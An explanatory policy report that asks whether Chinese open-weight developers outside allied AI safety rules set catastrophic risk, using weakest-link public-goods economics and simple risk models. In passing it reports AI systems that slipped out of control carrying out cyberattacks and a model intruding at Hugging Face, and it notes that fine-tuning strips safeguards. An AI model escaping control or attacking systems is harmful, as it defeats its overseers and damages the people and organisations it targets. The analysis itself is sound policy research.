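# Frontier AI Developers Outside Allied Safety Standards: Does the Weakest Link Set the Risk?

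## Whom do allied AI safety standards bind, and whom do they leave out?

A frontier developer is a company whose AI models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. The allied safety standards are a loose body of laws, testing arrangements and promises that the United States, its allies and their companies have built up since 2023 to keep such models from contributing to a catastrophe. In this field, catastrophic risk means the chance of mass casualties, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. The allied standards mostly do not bind the Chinese companies that also make capable models. This report calls a frontier developer in that position an outside developer.

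Much turns on how a company releases its model. Users reach a closed model only through a service that the developer controls, such as a website or a paid connection for programmers, so the developer can watch requests, refuse some of them, ban a customer or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is different. Its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output, are free for anyone to download, run and modify, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, define the term. (Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source, which would also require publishing the training data and code. Few developers do that.)

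Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train some into the model itself, so that it refuses, and build others into the service around it, such as filters that scan conversations for weapons questions. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets it without the service's safeguards, and can often undo the trained ones by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. The developer can't take back the release either, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models come with "no undo button". A rule about monitoring misuse can therefore bind the maker of a closed model for as long as the service runs, but a rule for open-weight models has to achieve nearly all of its effect before release.

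Four Chinese makers of open-weight models matter most here. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model set off the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history, at the chipmaker Nvidia, in January 2025. Alibaba, the technology and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen family, which comes in many sizes. Moonshot AI, another start-up, makes Kimi, known for coding and for operating software tools. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. These four are examples from a larger group. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. People around the world, including Americans, use these models.

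### The White House framework

The newest American instrument is the hardest to describe because the government has not published it. It began with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directed several agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. Their early access is supposed to help them secure critical infrastructure. The order creates no licensing requirement and states that none is intended. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of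 control.

It also doesn't mention nationality or open weights. Those limits come from the framework that the agencies finished in early August, which the public knows about only through people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. It also reports that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal story (Ramkumar, 2026), gives a narrower definition that covers only closed US models with leading capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, thought it might not cover Meta and SpaceX,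 and said that open-weight models from American firms such as Nvidia were exempt.

Accounts differ a little on whether the exemption covers only American open models or all open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that it covers all of them. The difference hardly matters for Chinese developers, because the framework relies on the cooperation of companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. One lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted the large overlap between the best open models and the best Chinese models. An exemption for all open models would therefore, among the most capable ones, mostly exempt Chinese models.

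The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told industry at the August briefing that they were considering extending the framework to cover them. "Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on the companies that the framework does cover. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns surfaced afterwards, and OpenAI held back its latest tools while the administration finished the text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October.

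### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

Companies had started setting their own safety standards earlier, and voluntarily. In a frontier safety policy, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for, at what level they become alarming, and what it will do then. OpenAI's policy, for instance, sets a "High" threshold in biology at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve published policies as of December 2025. Nine set out conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The dangers they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

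Nine of the twelve come from American companies or their subsidiaries, and none come from Chinese companies. The other three come from Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

A company is covered only if it has signed up or written a safety policy. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. The list of signatories that the British government published at the summit includes the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, so the commitments were never purely Western. But Z.ai is not among the twelve companies whose policies METR found a year and a half later. The commitments carry no penalty for failing to publish a policy, whether the signatory is Z.ai or a company from an allied country.

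### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks, as chatbots can) in the EU, wherever the company is based. 高 (2026) makes the same point in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On paper, the Act applies to DeepSeek and Alibaba just as it does to OpenAI.

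The EU AI Act's requirements for model providers depend on whether the model is open-source and whether it poses "systemic risk". The lighter set of duties covers technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, have only the last two duties. The heavier set applies to models with systemic risk, including open ones. Their providers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's list of such risks, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026), covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological,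 nuclear or radiological materials.

The Act presumes systemic risk when the training of a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is a test of size, and it fits the Chinese models awkwardly. Take DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

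6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V3's training compute is about a third of the European threshold. This is partly because V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the model's parameters process each token. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many Chinese developers have adopted this design, and that its efficiency suits companies that American export controls have left short of chips. The controls thus help keep Chinese models below a threshold meant to identify dangerous ones. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and newer models may well have crossed it, so the gap is not fixed.

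On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models got additional questions. By then, those providers were also supposed to have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or met its terms some other way. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and its signatories are expected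 to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies that received the requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had slipped out of control. Press reports have named no Chinese recipient. That is weak evidence that none exists, but it leaves open whether the Act binds Chinese developers in practice as well as formally. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a closed service, but ordering it to withdraw model weights would achieve much less once thousands of people have copied them.

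### California's SB 53 and the network of institutes

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also has no nationality test. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and reserves its main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law, as quoted by METR, requires these "large frontier developers" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, which had previously been voluntary. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

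Alibaba's revenue is many times the revenue threshold. Whether it is covered depends on how much computing it uses for a single model and on whether California could make a Chinese company comply. DeepSeek's V3 used only a thirtieth of the compute threshold. New York has also legislated on frontier models, though the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

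The last instrument, an international network of government AI safety institutes, binds no company. The institutes are public bodies that test advanced models, and the network's members compare testing methods. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Allied governments are still creating such institutes. Germany decided to create one in June 2026, and LawAI, a legal research institute, traces that decision to a statement Germany joined at Seoul two years earlier.

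The institutes have no authority over Chinese developers, but they can test Chinese models without permission because the weights can be downloaded. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Outside testers need the developer's consent to get more than ordinary customer access to a closed model, so in this respect an allied government can examine open-weight models more easily than its own companies' closed models.

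### Three ways of being outside

A developer can be "outside" the standards because it had no part in writing them, because they do not legally bind it, or because it does not practise what they require. People tend to treat these as the same thing, but a developer can easily be outside in one sense and not in another.

The EU's AI Act can bind developers from countries that had no vote on it. It applies to China's Alibaba, for example, if the company supplies a Qwen model to the European market. Developers can also adopt standards that no law requires, as Anthropic did at the start of the field, when it published its safety policy in September 2023. But even when a company is based in an allied country and has made safety commitments, its practice can be hard to confirm. Meta is American and has a published safety policy, yet when it released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025,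 it gave no public assessment of them against that policy, as Özcan and colleagues point out. The policy does not commit Meta to disclosing such assessments, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made one privately.

Under the legal definition of an outside developer given at the start, the four Chinese companies are entirely outside the White House framework, partly inside the AI Act, and inside or outside SB 53 depending on numbers they do not always publish. Z.ai also made a promise at Seoul that is not legally enforceable. China has its own rules for AI services, but those are not allied standards.

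### The argument under test

The worry about this patchwork is easy to state. Özcan and colleagues observe that a model which one company considers too dangerous to release openly can come out from another with hardly any evaluation. If so, the first company's caution may buy very little. Set out in steps, the argument goes:

1. Outside developers are capable enough to matter.
2. Their models are less well guarded than those of allied developers.
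3. Overall safety depends on the least guarded capable model.
4. So standards for allied developers alone leave most catastrophic risk unaddressed.

The second premise is about how well developers guard their models, but the conclusion is about which developers the law binds. A developer can guard its models well or badly whether or not an allied law binds it. Because the White House framework exempts open-weight models, the least guarded capable model could be an American one. In that case the problem would come from the allies' own rules, and bringing in the Chinese would not fix it.

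"Capable" is also ambiguous. In the first premise it might mean "nearly as good as the best American model", which is a moving standard, or "good enough to help someone cause a catastrophe", which is a fixed one. A model can fall further behind the leaders every year and still meet the fixed standard. The third premise is also stronger than the conclusion needs. If safety depended only on the least guarded capable model, improving any other model would achieve nothing, and allied-only standards would leave all of the risk in place. The conclusion is only that they would leave most of it, which can still hold if the least guarded model decides the outcome for some kinds of catastrophe and not for others.

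Each step of the argument needs its own evidence. The first premise depends on how many months Chinese models trail the leading American ones, and on whether that delay is long enough to matter. Testing the second requires comparing safeguards across Chinese and American models, both open and closed, and checking whether Chinese developers follow safety norms of their own. The third rests partly on economic theory about when the weakest contributor sets the outcome for everyone and when the strongest does. It also rests on evidence about which AI catastrophes fit the weakest-link pattern, and what safeguards on closed models still achieve once open models catch up. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion could fail if there is a way to extend allied rules to outside developers. It could also understate the risk if competition from developers without such rules leads the allies to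 loosen their own.

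## What do "weakest link" and "best shot" mean?

The idea that overall safety depends on the least guarded capable model comes from the economics of public goods. A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. National defence is the standard example, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, considers whether AI safety is another. Since the supplier can't exclude anyone, each beneficiary has a reason to free-ride, or leave others to pay. A government can make its citizens contribute through taxes. But no one can tax countries, so they supply international public goods voluntarily or not at all, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

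Economists used to assume that the available amount of a public good was simply the sum of what everyone put in. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of n parties, and X for the amount of the good that all of them end up with. Hirshleifer compared three rules:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
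- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If three parties contribute 1, 2 and 5 units, X is 8 under the sum rule, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 5 under the best-shot rule.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, describes Hirshleifer's illustration of the weakest link, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander owns a stretch of coast and decides how high a dyke to build there. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with a city wall. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of the wall, the builders' efforts add up. If it depends on the height of the wall's lowest point, the minimum counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the maximum counts.

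### Who contributes under each rule

Cutting greenhouse gases follows the sum rule. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a group of countries can reduce the harm even if it acts alone. But each country weighs the cost of its cuts against only its own share of the benefit, so the total falls short of what would be best for all. In Varian's two-party model, the party with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work and the other free-rides. A group that acts alone also faces what Barrett calls trade leakage. Its industries' costs rise, polluting production moves to countries outside the group, and the extra emissions there cancel part of the group's cuts.

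Free-riding makes no sense on Anarchia. Suppose islander A wants a dyke three metres high, while islander B, who worries less about floods, would pay for only two. A gains nothing from a third metre, because the water would come in over B's stretch. B can't leave the job to A either, since an undefended stretch would flood them both. So both build two metres. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a diagram in the original paper, finds the same outcome, with the less willing party setting the level and the other matching it. That level can still be too low for the island as a whole, and A may do better to help pay for B's dyke. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, similarly argues that weakest-link goods give each nation a reason to support the development and stability of all the others.

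But any matching height from zero to two metres is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither islander can gain by changing course alone. If A expects B to build one metre, for example, A will build one metre too, and B reasons the same way. Brooks illustrates the problem with a small textbook game. Each of two players can give up 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 if both contribute, so both come out 1 ahead. A player who contributes alone loses 1, and if neither contributes, both get 0. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only for a player who trusts the other to contribute too.

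The experimental evidence on whether people manage this is mixed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free-riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. But their players moved in turn, which makes trust much easier. Varian shows that when the second player can see what the first has done, only the best of the weakest-link equilibria survives. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, say the experimental evidence does not support the assumption that even identical players coordinate easily. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, let players set up a common institution. The theories they tested predicted that players would then reach the best outcome, but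 the players did not.

In theory, equal parties can supply a weakest-link good without a formal agreement, but unequal parties need one. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, find that agreements between unequal parties fail unless some of them compensate others. With such payments, inequality may even help. Varian shows that if parties differ in how burdensome they find effort, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is then more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome.

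A legal standard can help here. In Varian's model, a court sets a level of due care, and a party that falls below it pays for the other's losses if the system fails. The standard also helps with the problem of trust by giving everyone the same level to aim at. But it needs a court with power over every party, and countries have no such court.

Under the best-shot rule, a single party can supply the entire good. Asteroid defence is the usual example, because a country that deflects an asteroid saves all the others too. Barrett's chapter argues that if the benefit to the country that gains most exceeds the cost of the project, some country will probably supply the good, perhaps alone. Americans developed the polio vaccines for American use, for example, and now the whole world uses them. If no country's own benefit covers the cost but their combined benefit does, countries have to share the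 cost, as the members of CERN, the European physics laboratory, do. Anomaly adds that even a country that would gain from paying may hold back, since its leaders would prefer another capable country to pay.

### What a group can achieve without the rest

Disease eradication is the standard real-world example of a weakest-link problem. As long as smallpox survived in one country, the world had not eradicated it. Barrett's chapter estimates that eradicating the disease cost about $100 million more than controlling it would have, and that the benefit is about $1.35 billion a year. With future benefits discounted at 3% a year, the return is 459 to 1. The campaign still nearly failed. Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, and rich countries gave little beyond their compulsory contributions, although the United States alone stood to gain $150 million a year.

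The rich countries had nevertheless all eliminated smallpox at home before the global campaign began. They could not stop vaccinating on their own, because the disease could come back from abroad. So whether a group "achieves nothing" on its own depends on the good in question. Elimination at home protected these countries' citizens, even though it could not deliver eradication, which either happens or doesn't.

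Brooks makes a related objection to Anarchia itself. A careful islander can build a dyke around their whole plot, including the inland side. Suppose A and B each own half of a square island. Each has a coast as long as two sides of the square, so A can build three sides of dyke instead of two and be safe whatever B does. If B then defends the rest of the coast, the pair will have built five sides where four would have been enough. The weakest-link rule therefore holds only where careful parties can't protect themselves separately, or where doing so would cost too much.

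### Weaker links

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that pure weakest links are uncommon in international problems. More often, they think, countries face a "weaker link", where the smallest contribution matters most, the second smallest matters somewhat less, and so on. Hirshleifer's correction includes a formula for cases of this sort. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

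X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If all the weights equal 1, this is the ordinary sum. If w₁ is 1 and the others are 0, it is the pure weakest link. In a weaker-link case, larger contributions get smaller weights. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, contributions of 1, 2 and 5 units give a total of 3.25. Raising the largest contribution from 5 to 6 adds 0.25 to the total, while raising the smallest from 1 to 2 adds 1.

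Arce and Sandler give an example with two countries. If one country contributes a unit and the other contributes nothing, each gets a benefit worth 2, whereas under a pure weakest link each would get 0. A second unit raises the benefit to 3 if it comes from the same country and to 4 if it comes from the other. Acting alone therefore helps, but less than bringing in the other country. Their real cases include virus protection on computer networks and the policing of smuggling.

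When one country's effort alone does some good for both, however, free-riding becomes attractive again. In a second version of the example, the first unit from one country alone brings each country 3, later units from the same country add little, and each unit costs its contributor 2. Unless the countries choose at random, the only stable outcomes have one country contributing one unit and the other nothing. After costs, the contributor gets 1 and the free-rider 3, although both would get 4 if each contributed two units. A good that one country can partly supply alone can therefore attract less effort than a pure weakest link.

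### Mutual restraint

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global public goods into five classes, which the research group AI Impacts (2016) lists with Barrett's examples. Three are Hirshleifer's rules under slightly different names: single best effort, weakest link and aggregate effort. A fourth, coordination, covers common standards such as those for measuring time. The fifth, mutual restraint, differs from the contributions described so far because countries supply these goods by not doing something. It includes the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, and bans on nuclear testing and biotechnology research.

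Countries don't need to fund restraint jointly, but enforcing it is difficult because a country that abandons it may gain. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate the disease, since it could then stop vaccinating. By contrast, the last country with nuclear weapons might be tempted to keep them, because they would be especially valuable if its rivals had none. Norms can still sustain such restraint. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when doing so would have brought a military advantage, and AI Impacts, following Barrett, credits a taboo that means any use would damage a country's reputation.

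The term "mutual restraint" describes what countries contribute, not how their contributions combine. Non-use of nuclear weapons resembles a weakest link, because a single attack could end the record of non-use. Non-proliferation is more a matter of degree, because each country that goes without a bomb means one fewer arsenal, even if another country builds one. AI Impacts classes restraint in a government race towards superintelligent AI as mutual restraint, but treats the technical problem of making such a system safe, taken by itself, as a single best effort.

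The restraint also has to benefit people generally. Anomaly thinks Barrett stretches the idea too far by treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods, when it is unclear how many people have an informed opinion about either. People may agree that a catastrophe would be bad and still disagree about whether a particular ban is worth what they would give up.

### From goods to hazards

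Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods classifies defence against bioterrorism as a weakest link, because a pathogen released in any country would endanger all the others. This conflates the idea that one failure may be enough to cause a disaster with the idea that the least careful party alone determines how likely a disaster is. The first can be true without the second. A chain under a steadily growing load breaks at its weakest link, so strengthening any other link achieves nothing. But if links fail at random because of hidden flaws, any of them could break the chain, so improving any of them makes it safer.

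Random failures of this kind have a simple formula. Suppose that developer i has a chance pᵢ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the chances are independent, so that what happens at one developer doesn't change the odds at another. The chance that developer i causes no catastrophe is 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these numbers together gives the chance that nobody causes one, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

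P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In a hypothetical example, three allied developers each pose a 1% risk and two outside developers each pose a 2% risk. These figures are not estimates of the real risks.

P = 1 − 0.99³ × 0.98² ≈ 6.8%

If new rules halve the risk from every allied developer, the total falls to 5.4%. If they remove allied risk completely, it falls to 4.0%, which is 58% of the original. Under a pure minimum rule, the world is only as safe as its least careful developer, so the risk is 2% whatever the allies do.

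| Illustrative case | Independent hazards | Pure minimum rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| No new rules | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| Allied risk halved | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| Allied risk removed | 4.0% | 2.0% |

The starting totals differ because independent developers add separate dangers, whereas the minimum rule counts only the worst one. The argument about allied standards depends on the change down each column. Allied effort removes up to 2.9 percentage points of risk when the dangers are independent and none under the minimum rule.

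When the individual chances are small, P is close to their sum, which here is 7%. Independent hazards therefore roughly follow Hirshleifer's sum rule. A cut of one percentage point lowers P by about the same amount whichever developer makes it.

### When is most of the risk outside?

Let I be the chance that at least one allied developer (an insider) causes a catastrophe, and O the same chance for the outside developers. Then P = I + O − IO, where subtracting IO avoids double-counting the years in which both happen. Perfect allied rules would reduce I to zero and leave O. More than half of the original risk remains if:

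O > ½(I + O − IO)

which simplifies to:

O > I(1 − O)

For small chances, 1 − O is nearly 1, and I and O are close to the sums of the individual chances. So if allied rules work perfectly, most of the risk remains when the outsiders' summed risk exceeds the allies'. In the example, the outsiders' 2% + 2% is more than the allies' 1% + 1% + 1%. If each outsider's risk were 1.5%, the two groups' risks would be about equal. If allied rules only halve allied risk, 79% of the total remains in the example.

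"Weakest link" and "most of the risk lies outside" are therefore different claims. In the worked example, most of the risk is outside, but there is no weakest link in Hirshleifer's sense because every allied improvement lowers the total. Outsiders can account for most of the risk even if each is more careful than any ally. If five allied developers each carry a 1% risk and ten outsiders each carry 0.6%, the outsiders' risks add up to 6% and the allies' to 5%. The least careful developer can also be outside while most of the risk is inside, as with five allies at 1% each and a single outsider at 3%.

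The sums change if danger moves when the allies block it, much as pollution does under trade leakage. Let s be the share of the prevented allied risk that reappears at outside developers. For small chances, removing all the allied risk then leaves about O + sI, and this is more than half of the original total when:

O > (1 − 2s)I

If a quarter of the prevented risk moves, 4.75 of the original 7 points remain in the example, or 68%. Once s reaches one half, most of the risk remains even if the outsiders' original risk was tiny, as long as it was above zero. If all of the prevented risk moves, allied rules do not reduce the total risk, just as under the minimum rule. The value of s will differ between dangers. Someone refused help by one AI model can try another, but preventing an accident at one company does not cause an accident at the next.

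## Which kinds of AI catastrophe depend on the least careful developer?

In February, Anthropic (2026) made a general form of the weakest-link claim in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle catastrophic risks from its models. It argued that if one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

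The least careful developer may decide the outcome when attackers can choose which model to use, but may hardly matter when the danger is an accident at another company. The preceding argument misses this difference because it treats catastrophe as one danger.

### Misuse

A sensible attacker who wants an AI model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon picks the most capable model whose safeguards they can get around. That model also has to be good enough for the job.

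In a made-up example, a closed model with safeguards nobody can get around scores 90 on capability, and an open-weight model with no safeguards scores 75.

- If an attack needs a score of 70, the open model is good enough. The closed model's safeguards make no difference.
- If an attack needs 85, only the closed model could help, and its safeguards stop the attack.
- If an attack needs 95, no model can help yet.

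The closed model's safeguards therefore protect the range between 75 and 90. If those safeguards are good because of allied standards, the standards protect this range and nothing below it.

Misuse is thus a weakest-link problem, but only among the models that are capable enough for the attack in question. Write cᵢ for the capability of model i and gᵢ for the strength of its safeguards. The protection against an attack that needs capability r is:

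G(r) = the smallest gᵢ among all models with cᵢ ≥ r

When r is 70, the open model counts, so G is zero. When r is 85, only the closed model counts. The least careful developer therefore has no effect on the most demanding attacks if its models aren't good enough to help with them.

The band moves as models improve. Suppose both models gain 2.5 points a month:

| | Closed model | Open model | Attack needing 70 | Attack needing 85 | Attack needing 95 |
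|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Now | 90 | 75 | Open model helps | Safeguards stop it | No model can help |
| In 4 months | 100 | 85 | Open model helps | Open model helps | Safeguards stop it |
| In 8 months | 110 | 95 | Open model helps | Open model helps | Open model helps |

The band is always 15 points wide, but the protection against any particular attack is temporary. The closed model passed 85 two months ago and the open model will reach it in four months, so the safeguards hold off an attack requiring that level of capability for six months. This preparation window is the time defenders have between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones.

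A wider band can mean that danger arrives sooner. If the closed model speeds up to 5 points a month and the open model's pace doesn't change, the closed model will reach 100 in two months instead of four, while the open model will still take ten. The preparation window for an attack needing 100 grows from six months to eight, but only because the closed model becomes dangerous sooner. The world also has to depend on the closed model's safeguards for those two extra months.

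Events in 2026 resemble the example. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model, which, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that by July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of the leading American models.

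The most serious objection to the example is that safeguards on real closed models can fail. The bottom of the band is the best model that an attacker can misuse, whether open or closed. If attackers can get around the closed model's safeguards, they have a capability of 90 and the band disappears. The Decoder reports that developers' usage data already show people trying to misuse closed models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Allied standards therefore help determine whether a protected band exists.

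Those attempts also suggest that attackers don't always look for the least guarded model. Someone who asks a closed model for help with an attack that needs only 70 may be refused, noticed and banned, even though an open model would have helped. Safeguards on closed models can therefore stop some careless or badly informed attackers below the band, though a well-informed one will download the open model. For the careless or badly informed, misuse is closer to Arce and Sandler's "weaker link".

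The weakest-link rule probably fits biological attacks better than cyberattacks. A single engineered pandemic could be a catastrophe, whereas much of the damage from cyberattacks adds up over many incidents, so stopping some of the attackers removes some of the harm. Defence against biological attacks may also be slower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in a July 2026 company statement that AI could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In cybersecurity, defenders can often use the same models as attackers. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, says, though only in passing, that an open Chinese model helped the company Hugging Face fend off an intrusion by OpenAI's strongest model. This example illustrates how an unguarded model can be useful to both sides.

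The danger from authoritarian governments depends on the strongest model on each side rather than on the least careful developer. Amodei's main concern in the Anthropic statement is that such a government might build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. A government that controls its own developer has no need to get around anyone's safeguards. Amodei notes that the most dangerous model might never be released, because the developer could train it in secret for the army and the security services. Safety standards for allied models don't directly constrain the other side's models, and Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips. For misuse by terrorists and criminals, by contrast, Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, and says it "would need to be global" to be effective.

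### Loss of control

When an AI system escapes its developer's control, how much the least careful developer matters depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the most capable system or from every system above some level of capability. No attacker chooses the system in this case, so the risk doesn't come from attackers looking for the least protected one.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a theoretical study of two competing firms, assume that the most capable system determines the danger. Let A₁ and A₂ be the two firms' capabilities, and let X be the highest level of capability that is safe with current knowledge and institutions. The risk of disaster depends on:

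D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

If D is zero or less, there is no risk. Above zero, the risk never falls as D grows. Suppose the leader is at 90, the follower is at 75 and the safety threshold X is 80, so D is 10. If the leader had stopped at 80, D would be zero, and the follower would add no danger. Standards that bind only the leader would therefore be enough until the follower reached the threshold.

But X is the same for both firms in this model, so neither can be more careful than the other at the same level of capability. People worry about outside developers because their safety methods might be poorer. If the follower's methods were safe only up to 70, its system would already be dangerous at 75, whatever the leader did.

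Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider two ways of combining the risks. In their main version, every developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster. In the other, only the developer that wins the race can cause one, an assumption that also appears in a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. For two developers, let a be the chance that the leader's system is safe, b the chance that the follower's is safe, and q the chance that the leader wins. The chance of disaster is then:

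- If every developer is a hazard: 1 − ab
- If only the winner is a hazard: 1 − [qa + (1 − q)b]

In another example with invented numbers, an allied leader's system is 95% likely to be safe, an outside follower's system is 90% likely to be safe, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning.

| | Every developer is a hazard | Only the winner is a hazard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of disaster at the start | 14.5% | 6% |
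| Chance if the leader becomes perfectly safe | 10% | 2% |
| Share of the original risk that remains | 69% | 33% |

The same improvement by the same developer leaves most of the risk in one case and a third of it in the other. The result also depends on whether safety slows the leader down. If becoming perfectly safe cut the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 50%, the winner-only risk would be 5%, only slightly lower than at the start.

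A safe developer that builds the first very powerful AI system can protect everyone for good only if that system, or the people who control it, can prevent later disasters at less careful developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the winner-takes-all picture. It points to several independent catastrophic risks. Alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, removes only one of them, even if every frontier developer applies it. For instance, people might prevent misuse for some time and then fail as technology and institutions change, in which case a safe leader would only delay the danger.

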